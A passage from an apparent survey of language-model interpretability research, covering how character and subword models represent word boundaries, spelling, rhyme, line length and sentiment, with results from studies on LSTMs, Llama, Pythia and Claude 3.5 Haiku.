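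They grouped the states into 70 clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions, leaves out isolated points and doesn't need a preset number of clusters. They then labelled each state with the word before the space and that word's part of speech.

Some clusters reflected grammar or meaning. One contained only past-tense verbs such as "asked", "replied" and "remarked", always after a quotation. Another contained about 90% of the modal verbs, such as "will" and "could", along with "just" and "still", perhaps because these are spelled like "must" and "will". A third contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" in "it's", which the network can tell apart only by context.

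These are the most interesting cases, but 71% of the clusters either contained only one or two different words or were grouped by the preceding punctuation. Such clusters show only that the state retains the network's most recent input.

Hiebert and colleagues also made a vector for each word by averaging the hidden states at the space after each occurrence. For common words, the nearest neighbours often had related meanings, with "loved" close to "liked" and "soldier" close to "officer". For rarer words, the neighbours were often similar in spelling rather than meaning, and those of "food" were "foot", "folk", "fool", "fear" and "form".

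The word "deck" occurs once in the novel, as a verb, and its five nearest neighbours were all verbs. The spelling of "deck" does not suggest a verb, so the network may have used the words before it, "do not". But all five neighbours also start with "d", so spelling still had an influence.

To compare the vectors with human ratings of word similarity, they used a second model, trained on 5.8 million characters from a wider range of texts. Its correlations on 13 benchmarks ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, compared with 0.22 to 0.70 for skip-gram, a method designed to produce word vectors. The character model's states thus carried some information about meaning, but the small corpus makes it hard to say how much more a character model could learn.

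### How units divide the work across languages

The studies of boundary units covered only three languages, all European. *Character Eyes* (Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein, 2019) examined 24 languages, using part-of-speech taggers instead of language models. In each tagger, a character-level LSTM with 64 forward and 64 backward units processes each word separately, and a word-level network then assigns the tags. These taggers learn from labelled data and receive the word boundaries, so they have less to infer than a language model.

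For each word, they averaged the absolute value of a unit's activation over the letters and placed the result in one of 16 bins. They then calculated the mutual information between the bin b and the word's part of speech t:

score = Σ P(t, b) × ln [P(t, b) ÷ (P(t) × P(b))]

A unit's score is zero if its activation is unrelated to part of speech. The scores of all 128 units add up to a total for the language. Agglutinative languages, which build words from a chain of distinct morphemes, mostly had high totals, including Tamil (71.0), Coptic (58.1) and Hungarian (47.9). English had 16.0. Arabic (12.6) and Hebrew (11.4), which express much of their grammar by changing the vowels within a root, were near the bottom. Single units were most informative about grammar in languages that express it in fixed strings of letters.

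The ranking has exceptions, since Irish came second (62.0) but is not agglutinative. Part of the ranking may also reflect dataset size, which differs greatly between the languages, because mutual information tends to be overestimated when there are few words. With 16 bins and the 11 parts of speech in the analysis, a standard approximation puts the overestimate at about 75/N per unit for N words. For 500 words, that adds up to 19 over 128 units, more than the English total.

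Pinter and colleagues also examined whether the most informative units processed words forwards or backwards. In English, where most grammatical affixes are suffixes, 80% were backward units, which process the suffix first. In Coptic, which mainly uses prefixes, 71% were forward units. The researchers suggest that a unit's activation rises at the affix and stays high through the rest of the word. But Coptic was the only mainly prefixing language, and Hebrew (75% forward) and Indonesian (71% forward) do not fit the pattern, since both mostly use suffixes.

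A further experiment gave all 128 units to one direction. For agglutinative languages, a forward-only network raised tagging accuracy by 0.59 percentage points on average, and a backward-only network lowered it by 0.15. The best division of units can therefore vary by language, although the differences in accuracy are small.

### Character models against word models

Hahn and Baroni also trained word-level LSTMs with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and compared them with their character models on tests that seem to require knowledge of words. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

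| Test | Chance | Character LSTM | Word LSTM, known words only | Word LSTM, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: noun or verb | 50 | 89.0 | 97.4 | 53.5 |
| Italian: noun or verb | 50 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 62.5 |
| German: plurals formed by vowel change | 50 | 60.8 | 97.5 | 74.2 |
| Italian: gender of article and noun | 50 | 93.1 | 97.4 | not given |
| English: sentence completion | 20 | 59.0 | not given | 63.3 |

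In the German noun-or-verb test, all 1,000 words ended in "-en", so the ending did not distinguish nouns from verbs. Hahn and Baroni trained a linear probe on only 20 words and tested it on the rest. For the character model, the probe used the model's state after the word's last letter. To control for other spelling differences, they also tested an LSTM trained only to reproduce isolated words. The probe scored 65.1% on that LSTM, so much of the character model's success came from having processed words in context.

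The test does not control for how common the words are. The word model's vocabulary contained only 7.7% of the test words, about 77 of the 1,000, and these are the more frequent ones. It had to guess on the rest, which brought its score down to 53.5%. The word model's 97.4% therefore covers only 77 fairly common words, while the character model's 89.0% covers all 1,000, and Hahn and Baroni give no score for the character model on the 77 alone. The 53.5% mostly reflects the vocabulary's size, and a subword model would avoid most of the guessing.

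The plural test shows a weakness of the character model. Hahn and Baroni trained the probe on German plurals that add "-n", "-s" or "-e", then tested it on other kinds. The character model scored 78.8% on plurals that add "-r" but 60.8% on those that only change a vowel, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apple" and "apples"). The word model did better on the vowel-change plurals, even when it had to guess on unknown words. The character model's representation of "plural" seems to depend partly on the word having an added ending.

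The Italian gender test is a fairer comparison of the character and word models. The model has to give a higher probability to *il congeniale candidato* ("the congenial candidate", male) than to the same phrase with the feminine article *la*. The two phrases are equally long, the adjective does not indicate gender, and none of the adjective-noun combinations occurred in training. Hahn and Baroni excluded phrases with unknown words only for the word model, but they report that the character model did just slightly better on the reduced set. On known words, the character model therefore made more than twice as many errors as the word model (6.9% against 2.6%). However, it did slightly better than the word model at choosing the case that the German preposition *mit* ("with") requires.

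In the sentence-completion test, the model chooses one of five words to fill a gap in a sentence from a Sherlock Holmes story. Both models were trained on the same 41 million words of nineteenth-century novels, so the difference between their scores, 59.0% and 63.3%, is not due to the training text. When trained on Wikipedia instead, they scored only 34.1% and 37.1%. The training text therefore affected the scores much more than the input unit did.

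### Small units, missing spaces and the cost of finding words

In all these comparisons, the character models had no spaces, while the word models received every word boundary. Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Babble to Words* that this changes both the input unit and the boundary information. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022) had already separated the two in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, by training LSTMs on nine million words of transcribed audiobooks. Their grammar test measures whether the model can identify the grammatical sentence in a pair. Their meaning test compares the model's word representations with human similarity ratings and reports the correlation times 100.

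| Input | Grammar (%) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 66.7 | 33.0 |
| Characters with spaces | 63.0 | 2.7 |
| Characters without spaces | 60.6 | 2.5 |

On grammar, the character model without spaces scored 6.1 points below the word model. Switching to characters accounted for 3.7 points of the gap, and removing the spaces accounted for the other 2.4. On meaning, nearly all the loss came from switching to characters.

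The character models did better on a third test, distinguishing real words such as "brick" from non-words such as "blick". They scored about 94% with or without spaces. The word model scored 25%, because it replaces every non-word with the "unknown" token, which is often more probable than the real word.

Goriely and colleagues made a similar comparison with a transformer and 100 million words of text. On a grammar test, the subword model scored 77.8% and the character model 77.4%. Removing the spaces from the character model's text lowered its score to 75.1%. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the character model scored seven points lower than the subword model, and removing the spaces made little difference. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

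Hahn and Baroni's English word model is also an estimated three to five times as large as their English character model. It has a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of its 50,000 words, or 51 million weights, and may use another 51 million to turn its state into predictions. Most of its weights are therefore specific to individual words. The character model has about 22 million weights in total.

A character model has to learn where words begin and end, which is probably why it develops interpretable units that track word boundaries. A word-level model does not need them, since every token is already a word. Its units can track word classes instead, as Qian and colleagues found.

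The boundary units can hardly explain the character models' lower accuracy, because a single unit is a tiny share of a network with two or three thousand. Mapping letters to meanings, which van Merriënboer and colleagues described, probably uses more of the network's capacity. A researcher could test this by gradually widening the character model and checking whether its scores on grammar and meaning approach those of the word model, and whether the boundary unit remains as easy to find.

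## How subword transformers recover words and letters

A subword model receives longer pieces of text than a character model, but its tokeniser often cuts words in places unrelated to their meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the tokeniser of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the network has to work out the word from an arbitrary sequence, much as a character model has to find words in a stream of letters.

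Subword tokenisation also hides the letters, since the model receives only an index for each token. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that "apple" occurs 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary, in versions that differ in capitalisation or in the preceding character. The model receives these as 11 separate items and has to learn from the surrounding text that they are the same word with the same letters.

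### Gathering the pieces at the last token

Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so unless the context makes "northeastern" predictable, the network cannot represent the word before its last token, "astern".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured where Llama-2-7b combines the tokens of a split word. For 5,571 two-token words, they recorded how much the second token attended to the first in each of the model's 32 layers. Attention was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. Compared with these second tokens, single-token words attended much less to the preceding token in the early layers and more in the later ones. This suggests that the model combines a word's tokens early and makes little use of the first one afterwards.

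Feucht and colleagues found a related change in the states themselves. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a nearby token from the state at one position. For example, one probe was trained to predict "astern" from the state at "astern", and another to predict the preceding token, "he". At most positions, the probes could still identify these tokens several layers into the network. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both the current and preceding tokens. For single-token names, the probe for the preceding token stayed close to 100% accurate.

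Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure" and take it as a sign that the network has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole. They turned it into a score for any sequence of n tokens that starts at position p and ends at position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] ÷ (2n + 1)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probe, given the state at position t, assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and i = −2). Drops are added for tokens inside the sequence and subtracted for tokens before its start. Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The sequence "g", "ary" should score lower than the full name, because the probability of "Cal" also drops, and that drop is subtracted when "Cal" lies outside the sequence.

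Feucht and colleagues then used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. The method found under 2% of all the multi-token words and names in the articles, partly because it excluded any that occurred only once. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama-2-7b, so more words are already single tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is why it assembles larger units, but the two models also differ in other ways.

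### What the last token holds

Erasure shows that something has disappeared from the state, but not what replaced it. To find out, Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama-2-7b normally receives as one token, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces. At each layer, they found which of the model's input vectors was closest to the state at the last piece. If the network rebuilds "cats" from pieces ending in "ts", the state at "ts" should be closest to the vector for "cats". They repeated the test on words with typos, which also break words into unusual pieces.

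Words that always take several tokens have no single input vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues saved the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. They counted a trial as successful if the model wrote all the tokens of the original word.

| Words | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered in at least one layer |
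|---|---|---|
| One-token words, split at random | over 80% | 93.2% |
| One-token words with a typing error | about 40% | 66% |
| Words that always take several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row shows that Llama-2-7b can regenerate every piece of a word from a single state in layers 5 to 7. This seems to contradict the erasure result, in which Feucht and colleagues' probes stop detecting those pieces in the early layers. Both can be true if the state holds the identity of the word and later layers write the word out from that. In that case, the probes would miss the pieces because they can detect them only in a simple linear form.

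The repetition test did not recover about 23% of the multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the network may have no stored entry for these words. The test could also fail for other reasons, since it requires the model to interpret an internal state in a place where it normally receives an input vector.

In another experiment, they tested whether the states distinguish real words from invented ones. They made the invented words by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping each piece in a position where it normally occurs. A simple classifier that compared the state at each word's last token with its nearest neighbours was at chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. With the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%. The network therefore seems to recognise a word when it is complete. But the lower score may be partly because the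 beginning of a real word can continue in many ways, so it often doesn't determine whether the whole word is real.

### Retrieving the word

Attention can bring the pieces together, but the meaning of "northeastern" is not the sum of the meanings of "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The network also needs something like the dictionary lookup that van Merriënboer and colleagues described for character models. Kaplan and colleagues looked for it in the feedforward layers, the part of each transformer layer that processes each position separately.

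They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and checked the output of every feedforward layer at the second piece. In about 5% of the layers, this output was closest to the vector for the whole word. Removing those outputs lowered the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

This result is partly built into the method, because they removed the outputs that pointed to the word and then checked whether the state still did. A second test avoids the problem by looking at the model's answers. They split the names of countries in two and asked for the capital:

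| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random feedforward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country name removed | 41% |

Removing random outputs also did damage, so the relevant comparison is between 74% and 41%. The gap indicates the network uses the recovered name to answer the question.

### Words rebuilt from single characters

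In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters and fed them to three models trained on subwords. At each layer, they listed the five vocabulary items whose input vectors best matched each character's hidden state. Their recovery score is the percentage of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere in that layer's lists. The table shows each model's accuracy and its highest recovery score over all layers on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

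| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9 | 88.6% | 52.8% |

All three models rebuilt at least half of the tokens, but this score is a poor predictor of how well a model handles single characters. Qwen scored lowest and lost the least accuracy, while Llama scored higher and lost 36 points. Yang and colleagues report that within one family of models, stronger recovery in the early layers is associated with a smaller loss of accuracy. They found no single design feature that explains the differences between families.

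To test whether the models use the recovered words, they took the direction in the state that corresponds to a word's output vector w and removed it at each of the word's characters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here h is the state and ⟨h, w⟩ is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of h and w, which measures how far h points along w. The formula removes this component exactly only if w has length 1. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers, and hardly at all when it started in the late ones. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing these caused most of the drop in accuracy.

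However, each removal continued to the last layer, so removals that started earlier also affected more layers. Yang and colleagues do not report results for removing random directions in the same way, which would show how much of the damage is specific to the words.

The second intervention, which is easier to interpret, prevented the characters of a word from attending to one another. In the early layers, this lowered both accuracy and the recovery score. For the question "What is the capital of France?", blocking attention only among the letters of "France" reduced the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with a capital city, so the block removed the country's identity without disturbing the rest of the question.

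### Spelling in the token vectors

A token's input vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so it is the natural place to look for the token's spelling. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small character-level transformer to spell tokens from their input vectors alone. They used 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary for training and 1,000 others for testing. The transformer spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% for the Arabic model AraBERT-Large, but none with random vectors.

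The random control shows that the vectors contain something useful, but the probe could be relying on similar words. If "dog" is in the training set and its vector is close to that of "dogs", the probe can spell "dogs" with little information about its letters. Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 nearest neighbours of each test token from the training set, along with every token that shares its dictionary form. Scores for these three models fell to between 16.5% and 19.5%, so about half of the original success depended on related words.

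Even the lower scores probably underestimate the spelling information in the vectors. CharacterBERT builds its word vectors directly from letters, yet with the same filters the probe spelled only 12.9% of its words. The probe therefore misses spelling information that those vectors certainly contain.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a classifier for each letter of the alphabet to decide whether a token contains it, using equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter. Words with the same dictionary form were never split between the training and test data. The average F1 score was 93.7 for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, 84.3 for GPT-2, and 67.6 for GloVe, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word. Random vectors scored about 50.

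These scores are compatible with the modest spelling results. If each of the 26 answers about a token is right 94% of the time and the errors are independent, all 26 are right for about one token in five. Even 26 correct answers don't give the order of the letters or show which ones are doubled.

### Where the spelling comes from

Kaushal and Mahowald examined several explanations for how a model learns the letters of tokens that it never receives as letters. Alphabetical lists in the training text could teach first letters by grouping words that share them, but a probe of GPT-J's vectors found second letters almost as reliably (94.5%) as first letters (95.2%). Occasional spelled-out words such as "t h e" should mostly help common tokens, but the probe did no better on common tokens than on rare ones.

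Grammar explains part of the result. About 12% of English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs, so a representation that marks a token as an adverb also helps predict whether it contains a "y". To measure this effect, Kaushal and Mahowald gave their classifiers only grammatical information, such as the token's likely part of speech. The best version scored 61.2, well above the random control but far below the 93.7 for the full vectors.

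Kaushal and Mahowald put more weight on the variability of tokenisation. GPT-J's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole when a space precedes it, but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" when there is none. The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimate that a long word like this appears in over 200 different tokenisations in a large corpus. Learning separately that each variant is the same word would be laborious, while learning how the tokens are spelled would cover all of them.

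This explanation predicts that more variable tokenisation should produce more knowledge of letters. They tested it by training small sets of fixed word vectors on text in which they replaced a share of the normal tokenisations with random ones:

| Tokenisation of the training text | F1 score for letters |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's subwords | 63.2 |
| GPT-J's subwords, 5% of words split at random | 66.0 |
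| GPT-J's subwords, 50% of words split at random | 62.3 |

The prediction holds at low levels of variation. When half of the words are split at random, the score falls, probably because the small corpus gave the vectors too few examples of each token. The differences are only a few points, and nobody has shown that the effect is the same in a large transformer.

### Whether the missing letters cost anything

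Itzhak and Levy tested whether giving a model spelling information before training improves it. They started RoBERTa-Large with input vectors already trained for spelling, from which a new probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens, and then trained the model as usual. After the first 1,000 training steps, its loss never differed by more than 0.01 from that of a model that had started with random vectors. They concluded that the model can learn for itself whatever it needs to know about letters.

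Rabe and colleagues came to a different conclusion five years later. They added the letters permanently by averaging each token's vector with a combination of vectors for its first 16 bytes. This reduced the loss of a model with about 800 million parameters from 2.912 to 2.897. Across a range of model sizes, they estimate that the improvement is equivalent to using about 8% more computation. The improvement persisted when they trained a smaller model on ten times as much data.

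The two results are closer than they look. The gain of 0.015 is hardly larger than the 0.01 that Itzhak and Levy treated as no difference, although the losses come from different training tasks. Rabe and colleagues could detect such a small gain and judge its value because they trained pairs of models on the same data at several sizes. Their method also gives a rare token useful information from the start, because the token shares its byte vectors with thousands of common ones. When they left out each byte's position in the token, the loss was 2.899, so most of the benefit came from knowing which letters a token contains, in any order.

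The added letters helped much more on questions about spelling. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% for counting how often a letter appears in a word, and from 10.3% to 16.2% for naming the letter at a given position. Neither model could reverse a word, and both usually wrote it forwards, so having the letters in the input vector did not enable a model of this size to rearrange them.

### Sound and rhyme

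Subword models receive neither letters nor speech, and English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested how much information about pronunciation the models' internal states contain. They used 200 pairs of words that rhyme, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 that do not. The rhyming pairs all had different final letters, so a probe could not succeed by comparing endings. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 79.8% of the pairs correctly at its best layer, and one on GPT-2 classified 66.2% correctly. With random vectors, the score was about 50%.

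Liao and Shi then put slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and the tokeniser had to treat each letter separately. The best score rose to 85.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 79.1% for GPT-2. They also tested ByT5, a byte-level transformer. The 580-million-parameter version reached 81.0%, slightly more than Llama-3.1-8B on normal tokens, although Llama has about 14 times as many parameters. This supports the idea that coarse tokens make rhyme harder to represent. However, the gain from slashes in the internal states did not reliably carry over to the models' answers when Liao and Shi asked them directly whether two words rhyme.

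Liao and Shi also trained probes to predict the number of syllables in a word, and the probes did better when the word's tokens matched its syllables. They measured mismatch as the share of possible split points in a word where the token and syllable divisions differ. "Musical" has three syllables, "mu-si-cal". If a tokeniser splits it into "mus" and "ical", the divisions differ at three of the six possible points and the mismatch is 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes explained 94% of the variation in syllable count on words with no mismatch and 79% on words with a mismatch above 0.25.

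This comparison favours the matched words because a word whose tokens coincide with its syllables has as many tokens as syllables, so the probe can infer the syllable count from the number of tokens alone. Liao and Shi also used the models' states to predict the sounds of each word, where this shortcut is not available, and the advantage was smaller (39% against 35% at the best layer). They describe most of their analysis as correlational.

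### Counting characters that the model cannot see

A subword model faces a similar problem in text with a fixed line width, where it has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 30 characters and the line so far is "The film was unwatchable." The tokens in the earlier subword split have 3, 5, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 1 characters, or 25 in total. That leaves room for a space and "It" but not for a space and "Nothing". The model must therefore know the length of each token, keep a running total, work out the limit from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

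Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the running total as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse features divide this curve into stretches, with each feature active over a limited range of counts. They compare these features to place cells, which are brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location.

A circle is a simplified example of the advantages of representing a count along a curve instead of a straight line. If the count k lies along a single direction, any linear read-out of it can only rise or fall as k grows. If k is an angle θₖ on a circle, the read-out cos(θₖ − θₘ) peaks when k equals m, so a later layer can pick out a particular count. Neighbouring counts are also easier to distinguish, because eighty evenly spaced counts are 0.025 apart on a line from −1 to 1 but 0.079 apart around a circle of radius 1.

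The curve also helps the model compare the character count k with the line width w. Gurnee and colleagues describe attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer, as "twisting" one curve relative to another to estimate how much room is left. On the circle, this means rotating the count by an angle θ_d before comparing it with the width. The match is best when exactly d characters remain, so that k + d = w.

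By contrast, the line-position cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015 needed only one value, because every token in a character model has the same length. Tokenisation may therefore be one reason Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation is more complicated, but it can't be the only difference that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far larger, and it is a transformer rather than an LSTM. A byte-level transformer trained on the same text might also develop a curve.

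The two representations also require different detection methods. Correlation with line position would pick out the 2015 cell. But a feature active only around the middle of a line has almost no linear correlation with position, because its value rises in the first half and falls in the second. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports such hill-shaped features in openly available models. It also reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

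### Choosing the token and layer to read

Interpreting a feature therefore requires choosing which token position to examine. When "unwatchable" is split into subwords, the state at "un" can reflect only that piece and the text before it, and the same piece could begin "unlikely" or "unforgettable". The state at "able" is the first that can represent the whole word. A linear probe can still detect the piece "able" there in the early layers, but by the middle layers a representation of the word has largely replaced it. A feature active at this position may describe the ending, the word or a property of the word such as its negative tone. Comparing the feature's activity at "able" in "unwatchable" and "lovable" would help to distinguish these possibilities.

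The tokeniser can also split the same word differently in different places. A feature that responds to "dictionary" after a space may appear to be missing at the start of a line, where the word is split into "d" and "ictionary" and its representation forms at a different token and perhaps in a later layer. Averaging the states over a word's tokens doesn't solve this, because the average includes states from early tokens, where the network could not yet identify the word.

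Automatic labelling makes these mistakes easy to repeat on a large scale. Usually, a language model describes a feature from the passages in which the feature is most active. T-Tech found that such labels often miss a feature's role in counting. A feature that is active 40 to 50 characters into a line is active on whatever words appear there, and a list of those words doesn't show what they have in common unless it includes each word's position in its line.

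## Sentiment and other features in subword transformers

Most units in a subword transformer are harder to interpret than the sentiment unit of 2017 or the boundary units of character models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore began to look for features in combinations of units, first as single directions and later as dictionaries of directions.

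### Why one unit responds to many things

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has units by using a different combination of units for each feature. This works because most features are absent from any piece of text, so few combinations interfere with each other at once.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven openly available Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used probes limited to at most k units. With k = 1, the probe finds the single unit that best predicts a property.

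They searched for 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose words mean something different when they occur apart. Many individual units separated a compound almost perfectly from other word pairs that share one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same units responded to many unrelated sequences. "Social security" activated three units in one layer, each of which had many other triggers. The sum of their activations distinguished the term almost perfectly, because other sequences rarely activated all three.

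Tokenisation helps to explain why early layers use the same units to represent many token sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, far more than the number of units in any layer, but only one of them can end at a given position. Sequences that never occur together can share units with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues believe that a main function of the early layers is to build a "pseudo-vocabulary" of meaningful sequences from the tokeniser's pieces.

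Some properties do seem to have their own units, mostly in the middle layers, including whether the text is in French and whether it is Go code. In the smallest model, fixing the French unit at zero raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 units instead of 12,000, removing a French unit raised it by only 0.2%.

Mixed responses can arise because they improve prediction, as well as from a shortage of units. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on-off unit and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the unit is on only in A, the model predicts perfectly there but must choose among three equally likely tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ × log₂ 3 = 1.19 bits. If the unit is on in both A and B, the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens and loses 1 bit, so the unit with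 two meanings gives better predictions. Consistent with this, when Bricken and colleagues trained models to activate only one unit at a time, the units still had several meanings.

The transformer's design also gives little reason to expect sentiment to occupy just one entry of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Nothing acts on the entries of this vector one by one, as an LSTM's gates do on its cells.

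### Finding a direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They filled a template for short film reviews with positive or negative words, recorded the model's state at the adjective, and used five methods to find one candidate direction each.

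To test a direction, they used pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with opposite labels. They replaced the state's value along the direction with the value from the other phrase, left everything else unchanged, and counted how often the model's answer switched between "Positive" and "Negative". The table shows the best result over all layers of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

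| Method | Direction it picks | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | From the average negative state to the average positive one | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | The weights of a logistic regression | 16.8% |
| K-means | Between the centres of two clusters, found without labels | 14.8% |
| Principal components | The direction along which the states vary most | 12.3% |
| Distributed alignment search | Trained so that the replacement changes the model's answer | 53.5% |
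| Random | Any | 0.6% |

Tigges and colleagues regard the five directions as noisy versions of one. In the first layer of the small GPT-2 model, the cosines between them ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, while a random direction scored close to 0. That is strong agreement for a space with hundreds of dimensions. But a cosine of 0.87 is still an angle of about 30 degrees, and the search trained on the model's answers switched three times as many answers as any other method. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may overfit or push the model into unusual states. However, the direction it learned from the template reviews also switched over half of the answers on real reviews.

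The direction reflects more than whether individual words are positive or negative. In "You never fail", the state at "fail" is negative in the first layers and positive by the tenth. The directions found by the five methods showed this kind of reversal in 78% to 100% of 27 examples with negation. They carried over to the treebank best in the middle layers rather than the first, where the state is still close to the token's own vector.

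Subword tokens made these experiments easier to set up. Swapping states between two texts requires matching positions, so Tigges and colleagues paired phrases with the same number of tokens. Common adjectives are often single tokens, so they are easy to exchange. In a byte-level model, "incredible" has ten positions and "horrible" has eight, so a researcher would need a rule for aligning them.

### Removing the direction, and the role of commas

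Tigges and colleagues tested how much a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters depends on the sentiment direction by removing it. They used only treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They also measured the difference between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" before conversion to probabilities.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Fall in the score gap |
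|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token and layer | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole state at each comma replaced by the average comma state | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions removed at every token and layer | Changed by under 1% | Under 1% |

With two possible answers, chance is 50%, so the fall from 100% to 62% removes 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Donnelly and Roegiest had deleted the 2017 unit only from a classifier's input. Tigges and colleagues changed the model while it was running, which gives much better evidence that the model uses the feature. The model kept some ability, either because other directions also carry sentiment or because the identified direction was slightly wrong.

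Although commas express no opinion, removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered performance by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. Replacing the entire comma state lowered it by only one more point, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction. Measured by the score gap, commas account for a smaller share of the effect, about a quarter (18 of 71).

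Tigges and colleagues call this the "summarization motif": the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token and later reads it from there. They examined it more closely with short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They fixed the model's attention so that it could not shift to other tokens, then inserted values from a story with the opposite preferences. Changing only the words before the commas reduced the score gap by 38%, and changing only the commas reduced it by 37%.

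Neutral tokens became more important with distance. In a version with full stops, the stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the next sentence followed directly, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

This resembles the 2017 unit's jumps at the ends of phrases. A transformer needs such a summary less than an LSTM does, since it can attend directly to "hates" from any later position. It still stores one at the comma, possibly because the phrase is complete there and a later layer can then read one position instead of several. The experiments with commas also make it more plausible that the 2017 unit's late updates were useful.

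Granularity may matter little for this behaviour, since a comma is usually its own token in both byte and subword models. It does affect where a researcher should read the state. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) takes the state at the full stop as a language model's representation of a sentence, which fits the finding that meaning collects at punctuation.

### One sentiment direction or several

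Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found one universal sentiment direction or just the main trend among several related ones. They also point out that a single scale from negative to positive is hard to tell apart from separate positive and negative features. If one direction marks emotionally charged words of either kind and another marks their sign, the sum of the two represents positive sentiment and the difference represents negative sentiment, so either pair of directions describes the same states.

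The question is still open for newer models. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that linear probes can read sentiment throughout the layers of Llama models of several sizes, but also work showing that the direction found for a concept can change with the probe's training data. The paper therefore compares positive and negative versions of the same event while varying how the text uses sentiment, to test whether usage adds structure beyond one shared direction.

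### Sparse autoencoders

Tigges and colleagues started with a named property and looked for its direction. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's states, and a person then tries to name them.

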